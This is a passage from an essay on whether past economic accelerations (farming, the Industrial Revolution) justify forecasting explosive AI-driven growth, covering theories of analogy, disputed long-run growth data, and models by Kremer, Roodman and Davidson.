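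Next, we list what the proof depends on: formulas for area and perimeter, a fixed perimeter, and a theorem about where functions reach their maximum. We then check whether the target has counterparts to these. Boxes have formulas for volume and surface area, we are holding the surface area fixed, and a similar theorem covers functions of two variables. Nothing the proof depends on is known to be missing in three dimensions, so the difference in dimensions is not critical, and the guess about the cube deserves to be taken seriously.

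*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) reduces the check on an argument by analogy to two requirements. At least one of the critical features must be known to hold in the target, and none may be known to fail there. Meperidine meets both in the analogy with morphine. Like morphine, it makes the tails of mice curl, and the two drugs have somewhat similar chemical structures. Schaumann also knew of no difference that should prevent meperidine from relieving pain.

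Bartha defends the procedure with a thought experiment about a pharmacologist who knows morphine's structure and its effect on tails but has not yet discovered that it relieves pain. The pharmacologist would be wrong to dismiss that possibility, because later evidence will show that it deserved to be taken seriously. Schaumann's position with meperidine was the same in its critical features, so it called for the same attitude, and he should not have dismissed the possibility that meperidine relieves pain either.

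Bartha acknowledges that the argument may prove too much. One concern is that only a *known* critical difference counts against an analogy, so the less we know about the target, the easier the test is to pass. The usual textbook advice is the opposite, that ignorance of either case weakens the argument, and this is why Mill rejected Reid's argument for inhabited planets. Requiring at least one shared critical feature helps, but this requirement is easy to meet. For a target that does not yet exist, such as an AI takeoff, we may know of no critical differences mainly because we know so little about it.

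Walliser and colleagues instead object that "critical" is ambiguous and that Bartha lists criteria without showing how they combine to support a precise conclusion. Two people who disagree about what the prior association is will also disagree about which differences are critical. The model can't resolve their disagreement, but they can at least use it to identify what they disagree about.

### Determination rules

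Davies and Russell wanted a stronger condition, one that would make the conclusion certain. Suppose Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang of the same design, with the same engine and in the same condition. If Bob's car is worth $3,500, we can infer that John's is too. But if Bob's car is red, we can't infer that John's is red, because make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine a car's value but not its colour.

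They call this kind of background knowledge a determination rule. In its simplest form, it states that either everything with property P has property Q or nothing with P has Q. The general form uses functions:

If F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Here F stands for the shared features, such as a car's make and year, and G for the inferred one, such as its price. The rule is that any two cars with the same F must have the same G. Given this rule and the price of one car, the price of any other car with the same F follows.

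An analogy based on a determination rule still needs a source. Under the rule, all such Mustangs have the same value, but we have to know what one of them, such as Bob's, is worth before we can infer the value of John's. If we already knew that every such Mustang is worth $3,500, we could value John's car without looking at Bob's, and the analogy would be redundant.

We seldom have such a rule when we need an analogy. Schaumann did not know everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain, and the drugs were similar in structure but not identical. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted, which they could not do if they had to know all the relevant factors first. Bartha argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that establishing the rule is at least as hard as justifying the original argument.

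Weaker rules are easier to find. Davies and Russell mention that nationality determines native language "with a few exceptions", and Davies later defined a statistical version, called uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). Walliser and colleagues allow the rule to be only a hypothesis, in which case our confidence in the conclusion depends directly on our confidence in the hypothesis.

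Hanson's assumption that every speed-up comes from the same unchanging distribution works like a weak determination rule. Combined with the past cases, it gives a range of likely speed-ups but not an exact figure. The past cases are not redundant, because the assumption gives no numbers without them. But the forecast depends mostly on the assumption, and a more accurate doubling time for farming will not persuade someone who doubts it.

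### Norton: facts instead of rules

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks it is a mistake to search for general conditions that make an analogy sound. The simplest form of the argument, that two things alike in one way are alike in another, fails too often. Whales resemble fish but do not have gills. Requiring a causal connection between the two features does not help, because living under water is causally connected with having gills. Each refinement lets through some bad arguments or blocks some good ones, so philosophers add another, and Norton sees no reason why this should end.

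Norton proposes that an analogy is always justified by some particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit area, as mountain tops on earth do at sunrise. For Norton, the fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight produce the patterns of light and dark on both the moon and the earth. Given this fact, geometry alone shows that the bright points are high ground, and Galileo calculated that the tallest peak rose about four miles.

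Once we have this fact, we hardly need the comparison with the earth. Galileo could just as well have pointed to a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The uncertain step came earlier, when he decided that the dark patches were shadows. Norton advises us to judge the argument by investigating that claim about the moon, rather than by counting the ways the moon is like the earth.

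Physicists treated a later analogy in this way when, in the 1930s, they modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by something like surface tension. In their treatise on nuclear physics, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences, then derived predictions and compared them with measurements instead of weighing one list against the other. The predictions were poor for the energy levels of nuclei but good for the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. No overall score for similarity could have shown which of these features the analogy would predict well.

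Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal rule exists, but objects that people often have to judge an analogy before anyone has found the fact that would justify it. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared the light given off by hydrogen, which appears only at certain frequencies, with the notes of a tuning fork. They therefore looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since this was what they hoped to find out. Bartha argues that their reasoning had no justification under Norton's theory, whereas under his own the analogy was a sensible reason to look for such ratios, even though the idea turned out to be wrong.

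Meperidine also fits Bartha's description. The fact of analogy would be that the two drugs act on the body in the same way. Schaumann had little evidence for this beyond the similarities he started with, and the experiments that confirmed his guess also gave the first good reason to believe that the drugs act in the same way.

Neither philosopher settles the kind of case forecasters face. Norton's advice is hard to follow when the target lies in the future, because nobody can examine it yet. To establish that an AI takeoff will have the same causes as industrial growth, a forecaster would already need to know most of what the analogy was supposed to reveal. This problem is known as the extrapolator's circle. Forecasters can apply Bartha's test in advance, but they have to judge which features are critical, and passing the test establishes only that the conclusion is worth pursuing.

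### Worth investigating, or more probable?

"Plausible" has two meanings in these debates. It can mean that we have enough reason to investigate a hypothesis, beyond the fact that it might be true, and a hypothesis either meets this standard or does not. Plausibility can also be a matter of degree, in which case an argument makes a hypothesis more plausible by raising its probability.

Schaumann needed only the first kind. The curled tails were a good reason to give meperidine to some rats, but not to give it to patients without further tests. Those tests provided nearly all the evidence that made the conclusion probable. Darwin similarly wrote that the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify checking whether the hypothesis explained a large body of facts.

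Bartha defends his two conditions only for the first meaning. He explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy why the second meaning is harder. On the standard Bayesian account, only new evidence can raise a probability, and an argument by analogy often adds none because its premises are already known. An analogy might still affect how probable a new hypothesis should be before any evidence comes in, but Bartha knows of no rule for how large that effect should be.

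The difference between the two meanings of "plausible" matters more for growth forecasts than for drug research. A pharmacologist who thinks a hypothesis is worth investigating can test it by experiment, so it makes little difference if the original analogy was weak. Economists can't run an experimental AI takeoff. They can investigate the hypothesis indirectly, by modelling the effects of automation or watching for early signs in the data, but for now a forecaster who cites the Industrial Revolution in support of a 30 percent chance of explosive growth needs the analogy to support that probability. Showing only that explosive growth deserves study does not justify choosing 30 percent over 3 percent.

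### Four tests for the growth-mode argument

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but together they suggest four questions to ask about the argument from past transitions.

1. **Is the pattern in the source real?** Everyone agreed that morphine relieves pain. The claim that world product has grown in separate modes, with speed-ups of similar size between them, is an interpretation of rough estimates. If the pattern is an artefact of the data or the choice of curve, the analogy has nothing to carry over to AI.

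2. **What connects the features of the source?** A sound argument needs a prior association between the conditions before a transition and the faster growth after it. A causal account of why farming and industry sped up growth would be best. A correlation could also serve, as it did for Franklin, if it were strong enough.

3. **Does AI share the critical features?** These are the features on which the connection depends, and at least some of them must be known to hold for AI. Being a revolutionary technology is not enough unless this is what made growth speed up in the past.

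4. **Is any critical difference known?** An AI takeoff would differ from the coming of farming in thousands of ways, most of them irrelevant. A single difference could still defeat the argument if the earlier accelerations depended on something that AI lacks, or if something now prevents it from having the same effect.

Each question needs a separate answer for each conclusion, because the critical features can differ from one conclusion to another. A feature that explains why growth sped up may be irrelevant to how abruptly it sped up or who became richer.

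## Is there a reliable pattern in the historical record?

Hanson's argument depends on two separate accelerations in world economic growth, with long stretches of steady growth between them. Everyone agrees that the world economy grows much faster now than it did in 1000 BCE, but the figures that might show this more specific pattern are mostly informed guesses for the time before about 1700.

### Where the ancient figures come from

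Most long-run estimates of world population rely on an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Scholars in this tradition combine the occasional ancient census with studies of how many people different kinds of farming could feed. McEvedy and Jones defended their early figures, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman).

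*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, reports that published series rarely differ by more than 30 percent. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because scholars often copied or adjusted each other's figures. Ben Garfinkel, whose 2020 review started the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, traced one widely used set of figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

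HYDE, a population database for climate modelling, has error ranges of ±1 percent for the year 2000, ±25 percent for 1700, ±75 percent for 1 CE and ±100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Its compilers do not say how likely the true figure is to lie within these ranges.

The figures for the time before farming are worse. Hanson's foraging mode depends on Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE, and Roodman found what looks like an arithmetic error in it. Weiss multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BCE, so correcting the multiplication does not give a believable number either. Hanson's other early estimate comes from genetic evidence about the size of a breeding population, which is not the same as the number of people alive. The foraging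 doubling time of 224,000 years therefore rests on very little evidence, and so does the speed-up that Hanson calculates for farming.

Roodman's figures for income per person are uncertain too. Apart from the $400 a year for 10,000 BCE, he takes them from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1 CE, 1000 and various dates from 1500 onwards, and fills the gaps by assuming that income moved in step with population. This assumption can get the direction of change wrong. European incomes probably rose after the Black Death, but average world income in Roodman's series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Hanson relied on De Long's method, which implies that income rose substantially between 1 CE and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly.

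Errors of this size matter more for growth rates than for levels. Christiano gives an example in a comment on Garfinkel's review. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, then at the same rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the 10,000 years before that. This is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the usual figure for 1 CE is too low, population may only have doubled between then and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown a hundredfold over the earlier 10,000 years, which is quite plausible, so the evidence for a speed-up disappears.

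### Three readings of the same curve

People who use these figures describe the history of growth in three ways:

| Reading | Growth rate before about 1700 | The coming of industry |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modes | Steady among foragers, then steady and much higher among farmers | A change to a third steady rate |
| Continuous acceleration | Rising throughout, with random ups and downs | More of the same rise |
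| Single break | Low and irregular since farming began, with no lasting upward trend | A one-off change that ended the old pattern |

One equation is useful for comparing them:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, Y^B is always 1, so the growth rate is s and the economy grows exponentially. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate still rises as the economy expands, but less than proportionally.

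Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. When B is 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. When B is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, and a series that also starts with a 100-year doubling takes about 315 years in total.

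On the continuous-acceleration reading, B is above 0 throughout history. On the separate-modes reading, B is 0 within each mode, and s jumps when a new mode takes over. On the single-break reading, B is roughly 0 from the start of farming until the break.

### Roodman's model and the year 1820

A plain hyperbola has no room for plagues, wars or luck, so Roodman added two terms:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

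The constant δ (delta) allows for the loss of knowledge and equipment over time. The shocks have lasting effects because a plague that shrinks output also lowers Y^B, which slows later growth. Roodman fitted the model to 36 estimates of world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The best-fitting value of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, far from both 0 and 1.

Roodman then used the fitted model to generate alternative histories from the same starting point. In a sample of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. He had fitted the model to that same series, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

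As a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to world product figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual world product in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. One such result could be chance, but the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time to include the latest growth. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the model's predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman takes the run of high figures as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

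Recent growth has fallen far short of a plain hyperbola, in which the growth rate equals 1 / (B × years left before infinity). With a B of 0.55 and infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent. Growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7 percent.

The choice of data affects the results, though B stays above 0. In the four versions of the series that Roodman tried, B ranged from 0.43 to 0.63, and the median date at which output reaches infinity was 2041 in one version and 2060 in another. When he scaled the early figures down and then up by as much as a factor of 2.7, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Each of these tests shifted all the early figures in the same direction, so neither shows what would happen if only the figure for 1 CE were badly wrong. Fitting the model to population instead of output moves the median date to 2175.

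### The record before 1700

Garfinkel objects that a fit to the whole series cannot distinguish continuous acceleration from a single break. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by exactly 2 percent a year since, a regression on the whole series would still put B significantly above 0, even though the growth rate changed only once. To find out whether the Industrial Revolution continued an existing trend, we have to look for that trend in pre-industrial data.

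Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and got a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. As he added later data, B did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750. When he gave more weight to growth rates measured over longer intervals, B was significantly above 0 for most of the period, but mainly because of one data point, covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that point, B was again not significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

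The regression did not find acceleration, but that does not show there was none. The interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes both exponential growth and a B of 0.4, which would eventually send the economy to infinity. Garfinkel gives the regression little weight because he considers the data unreliable. He concludes that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend, and that we know little about growth before industrialization.

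Short bursts of growth also make it hard to tell when a lasting acceleration began. According to McEvedy and Jones, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. Europe's population grew by about 50 percent between 1500 and 1700, according to a common estimate. China's burst did not lead to an industrial revolution, so Europe's two centuries of fast growth before 1700 are not, on their own, a sign that a lasting acceleration had begun.

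### The argument over what counts as a better fit

Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too poor to show acceleration, but he did not think this helped the rival readings much. The best figures come from after 1500, and they show the growth rate rising over several centuries, whereas a series of steady modes should show one constant rate and then another. He also thought it wrong to weight every century equally. If accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, a period in which output doubled many times is more informative than a longer one in which it hardly grew. On that basis, the years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE supply only about a third of the relevant evidence.

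Garfinkel replied that any transition lasting a few centuries looks like acceleration while it is happening. The world total also combines regions at different stages, so there is no reason to expect it to follow a neat curve. The period after 1500 began with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which allowed farmers in Europe and China to feed many more people.

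Roodman criticized both Hanson's paper and Garfinkel's review for not specifying how the errors should behave. Without a rule about the errors, such as that one high error should not make the next likely to be high, any curve fits the data, including the outline of the Manhattan skyline. He also pointed out that the review often tested whether B was 1, although any B above 0 leads to infinity.

Garfinkel accepted both criticisms and proposed a standard. If we had accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the noise, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. His own interval ended at about 0.5, so the hyperbola is close to the borderline on the existing data.

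The participants disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Garfinkel wanted to know whether the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend, and only the earlier data can answer that. Someone extrapolating world product has no reason to discard the best figures. The analogy with AI depends mainly on Garfinkel's question, because if growth had been accelerating all along, farming and industry were not separate events from which to predict a third.

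By the end, the participants' views did not differ much. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and Garfinkel did not think a single break was much more likely than a noisy hyperbola.

### Foragers and farmers in the radiocarbon record

Radiocarbon dating gives archaeologists evidence about past populations that does not depend on McEvedy and Jones. It estimates the age of charcoal, bone and other organic remains. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated finds from each period is a rough guide to how population changed.

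In the regional studies that Garfinkel reviewed, population often surges within a fairly short period and then levels off or falls. Researchers tend to attribute the surges to intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around each surge, average growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. If these figures are right, growth did not speed up much between early farming and the late Middle Ages. Garfinkel worked from published graphs without analysing the data himself, and he gave about a one in three chance that they could not help distinguish the readings at all.

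Christiano was more doubtful. The surges come at different times in different places, and it is often unclear why intensive farming began when it did and not earlier. He had also simulated continuous growth with random shocks, and found that two curves joined together often fit the results well even though the underlying process had no break.

Skeletons provide a partial check, because a growing population has many children and leaves a larger share of young skeletons. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that skeletons from before farming are consistent with a stationary population. After farming arrived, the share of young skeletons suggests about 720 years of growth, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses radiocarbon dates from the central Mediterranean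 to show a similar rise in population, which began with farming around 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later.

If these studies are right, farming caused a one-time rise in each region's population over several centuries, but not a lasting increase in its growth rate. The world total could still have risen fairly steadily as farming spread from region to region. But treating farming as a growth mode means assuming a lasting change in the growth rate, and the regional evidence for that is poor.

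The foraging mode has a related problem. Hanson's growth rate for foragers is about 0.0003 percent a year. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen 2020) reports that radiocarbon studies of foragers in Australia, and in Wyoming and Colorado, give about 0.04 percent, or a doubling every 1,750 years. This is more than a hundred times Hanson's rate for foragers and half his rate for farmers. Forager groups that anthropologists have observed directly grow much faster, mostly by 1 to 2 percent a year. At the 1 to 3 percent usually cited for such groups, 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years.

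Tallavaara and Jørgensen explain the gap by proposing that forager populations repeatedly boomed and crashed. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland show growth of 1 to 3 percent a year, interrupted by sharp falls, one during a war and others when game was scarce. To see whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such cycles, they simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drew 5,000 artificial dates from it. The resulting curve showed only the long-run average. They argue that this average follows the amount of food the environment can supply, and that forager populations cannot keep growing unless that amount increases. In that case, foraging had no steady growth rate of its own, and calling it a growth mode is misleading.

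### Other evidence of growth before 1800

The historian Ian Morris thinks that reading economic history as having a single break ignores most of it. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, estimated how much energy each person in the leading societies captured per day since 14,000 BCE, including food, fuel and animal power. Growth was very slow at first, then sped up after ploughing began around 6000 BCE, after the first governments appeared around 3000 BCE, and with intercontinental trade around 1600. Fossil fuels raised it much further after 1800. There were also long reversals, and energy capture did not regain its Roman level until about 1100, in Song China.

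Morris's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing changed before 1800. They are weaker evidence against Garfinkel's version of the single break, which concerns growth in total world output. Morris measures energy per person at the peak, and his figures require a good deal of judgment about the archaeological evidence. He also finds five centuries of decline after 100 CE, which is a problem for any theory of smooth acceleration.

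England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model is:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how important land is in production. More workers on the same land earn less each, unless productivity rises. Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the population, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more.

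From the seventeenth century, wages were higher than their earlier relationship with population would predict. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster output growth in the Industrial Revolution to steam power making production less dependent on land, rather than to productivity growth. The version they published in 2025 still dates the start of productivity growth to 1600.

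These results suggest that the transition took more than two centuries in England, where it came early. They do not rule out a slow acceleration before that. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the very slow growth implied by world population estimates for 1200 to 1500 is within their own margin of error. Experts disagree even about England. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

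### Which readings survive

The simplest version of each reading does not fit the evidence. Growth rose gradually after 1500, which conflicts with a series of steady modes and sudden switches between them. A smooth hyperbola underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1990, and Roodman's and Garfinkel's estimates of B are both below 1. A sudden break in 1800 conflicts with the two centuries of productivity growth in England before it.

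Looser versions of all three patterns still fit the record: modes that overlap for centuries, as in Hanson's preferred model; continuous acceleration with large shocks whose effects last for generations; and a single break that takes 200 or 300 years. World totals are a poor way to choose among them, because a new and fast-growing part of the economy hardly affects the total while it is small. The economic historian Anton Howes notes in the discussion of Garfinkel's review that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might have had a negligible effect on output, since most of the economy was farming.

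The evidence for a lasting increase in growth is stronger for the Industrial Revolution than for farming. Growth certainly sped up around the time of the Industrial Revolution and has stayed far above its earlier level. Farming increased the number of people the world could support, but the evidence on whether it permanently raised the growth rate, and by how much, is weak. Hanson's factor of about 250 for the farming speed-up should therefore carry very little weight in a forecast.

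### Which conclusions about AI depend on the choice

A faster mode is possible on any of the three readings, because growth rose enormously on all of them. Choosing between them doesn't help predict who would gain, because they describe only world totals.

The choice of model affects how abrupt we should expect an AI takeoff to be. With a B of 0.55, each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last, so the economy would complete a four-year doubling well before it began a one-year doubling. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If growth came in separate modes, the takeoff could be slow or fast, depending on whether the next transition resembles the one to farming or the one to industry in Hanson's model. If there was only a single break, we have one example of a transition, and it was gradual.

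Only the separate-modes reading gives a specific new growth rate, because it uses the size of past speed-ups to estimate the next one. A hyperbola has no new steady rate to predict, because the growth rate keeps rising until something outside the model stops it. A single break provides only one speed-up, so there is no way to tell whether it was typical.

The choice of pattern affects timing most. Roodman's curve points to the middle of this century, Hanson's modes give dates spread over two centuries, and a single break gives no date. *A note on historical economic growth* argues that replacing continuous acceleration with separate modes would change little, because Hanson's extrapolation also implies a dramatic change this century. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that the Industrial Revolution was a one-time event. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that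 growth will not accelerate again, even though an explosion is almost inevitable in his model.

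## What caused the earlier accelerations, and does AI share those causes?

Even if growth sped up with industry, and perhaps with farming, we can learn little about AI from this unless we know why it did. In Bartha's terms, the prior association would be whatever connected the earlier conditions to faster growth. The analogy fails if AI lacks something that connection depends on.

Researchers disagree about what caused the earlier accelerations. Some economists think growth sped up because there were more people to have ideas. Many historians explain the Industrial Revolution by Britain's particular mix of wages, coal, trade, science and institutions. Hanson suggests that an economy has to reach a certain size or density before it can grow in a new way. Whether AI shares the cause may depend on which account is right.

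### More people, more ideas

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plough. Inventing something takes the same resources however many people go on to use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve everyone's technology faster. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined this argument with Thomas Malthus's claim that the available technology limits population.

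In Kremer's model, output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, which we can set to 1:

Y = A × p^α

The power α is between 0 and 1, so doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles output. Dividing by p gives income per person:

y = A / p^(1 − α)

If better technology raises income above subsistence, the population grows until income has fallen back. Kremer assumes at first that this happens instantly, so y stays constant. Then A and p^(1 − α) must grow at the same rate, which means:

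growth rate of A = (1 − α) × growth rate of p

He also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. If g measures how productive each person is at research, then:

growth rate of A = g × p

Setting the two expressions equal gives Kremer's result:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

In the ideas feedback loop, ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. With this loop, a population twice as large has twice the growth rate. If technology instead improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population size, population would also grow at a constant rate.

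The loop can continue even if invention gets harder. In a version by the economist Charles Jones, technology grows at a rate of g × p / A^c. When c is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more effort as technology advances. If c is 1 and α is 2/3, the population's growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3), so a population eight times as large grows four times as fast, instead of eight times as fast when c is 0.

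### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points faster. For 1930, when the world had about 2 billion people, the fitted line gives growth of 1.04 percent a year, and actual growth over the following decade was 1.08 percent a year. The line explains 92 percent of the variation in growth rates and passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. Three other population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

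The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the largest populations are all recent and have the most influence on the line. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope barely changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent. Garfinkel pointed out that a single jump in growth around 1800 would also produce a rising line.

Kremer answered that growth had sped up long before industrialization. By his estimates, population grew 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. But the acceleration disappears if the population in 1 CE was 75 percent higher than he estimated, an error within HYDE's uncertainty range.

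His second test does not need ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared them around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage:

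| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

The regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the Australians were foragers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

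This is better evidence that more people produce more technology, but it comes from only a few cases. Kremer inferred the starting populations from land area, and a larger region may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suitable for farming. His formula also fits the numbers poorly. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if the feedback is more than six times as strong as in his regression. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate. He suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality explain part of the gap.

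Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated regardless of population, because each invention made the next one easier. This explanation fits the historical record only if the growth rate of technology rises eightfold whenever the level of technology doubles. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose by nowhere near that much. Acceleration therefore seems to require a growing number of inventors as well as a growing stock of inventions. This matters for AI because better machines alone have not been enough to speed up growth in the past.

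### Why the loop stopped

If α is 2/3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep incomes at subsistence. Once technology improves by 1 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent a year. World population growth has never exceeded 2.1 percent, so income per person must rise. In Kremer's fuller model, income eventually reaches a level above which population growth slows. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, and families that spend more on education may choose to have fewer children.

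Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy dates this change in developed countries to about 1880. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer led to larger populations. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, but most research took place in countries where birth rates had already fallen.

Jones's formula explains why growth could then become steady. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, technology's growth rate settles at n / c. The growing number of researchers makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising because extra output no longer produces extra people. Over the last 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate.

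The timing fits, but it does not prove that falling birth rates stopped growth from accelerating. Another possible cause is that ideas became harder to find at a faster rate in the twentieth century. Davidson investigated this and found that, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output. These calculations assume that the loop was driving growth. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a one-off change, there was no loop to break, and steady growth since 1900 does not need to be explained by one breaking. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

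### Workers that output can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, since a richer economy can build more of them. Labour was accumulable while extra food meant extra people. Davidson argues that AI could make labour accumulable again.

If AI robots could do any job a person can do, at lower cost, total labour would be the number of people plus the number of robots, and a company that wanted more labour could build it. More ideas would raise output, higher output would pay for more robots, and more robots would produce more ideas. Davidson argues that if the old loop made growth accelerate, we should expect by default that this one will too.

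To see why growth would speed up, suppose we built an exact copy of every factory and filled the copies with AI workers. Output would double without a single new idea, because both sets of factories could use the same designs. If the larger workforce also improved the designs, output would more than double. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the exact condition. Suppose that doubling all accumulable inputs multiplies output by 2^β, and that doubling investment in research eventually multiplies technology by 2^r. Doing both multiplies output by 2^(β + r), so growth accelerates if:

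β + r > 1

They take r to be about 0.32, based on a study of how much harder ideas have become to find in the United States. If copying every factory doubles output, β is 1, and the combined effect is 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Growth would accelerate for any β above 0.68, so it could accelerate even if fixed inputs such as land held output back somewhat.

Cheap AI workers could produce very fast growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker at the hardware prices of the time. They calculate that an economy that saved a fifth of its output and invested it in such workers and other capital could grow by more than 30 percent a year. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and AI workers as productive as the average American.

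Davidson thinks growth above 30 percent would require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, doing research and adopting new technology. Automating a fixed set of tasks gives only a temporary boost. Economies have automated parts of production and research for more than a century while growth in the richest countries stayed near 2 percent, so AI would have to do something that earlier machines did not.

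Past population growth increased every kind of labour at once, because a farmer's child could grow up to plough, build, trade, invent and raise children. AI may not do the same, and Kremer's equations do not show this difference. If AI can do only some jobs, building more of it increases some kinds of labour and leaves others scarce, and the remaining human tasks hold back output. The loop returns only if AI replaces people as well as their tools, since extra laptops, for example, are useless once everyone who needs one has one.

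Adding AI researchers may also help less than adding human inventors. In Kremer's model, a larger population has more people lucky or clever enough to invent something. A million copies of one AI system share the same training, so they may be less varied than a million people and may all miss the same idea. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related objection that standard growth models count only the total amount of research labour, which implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher.

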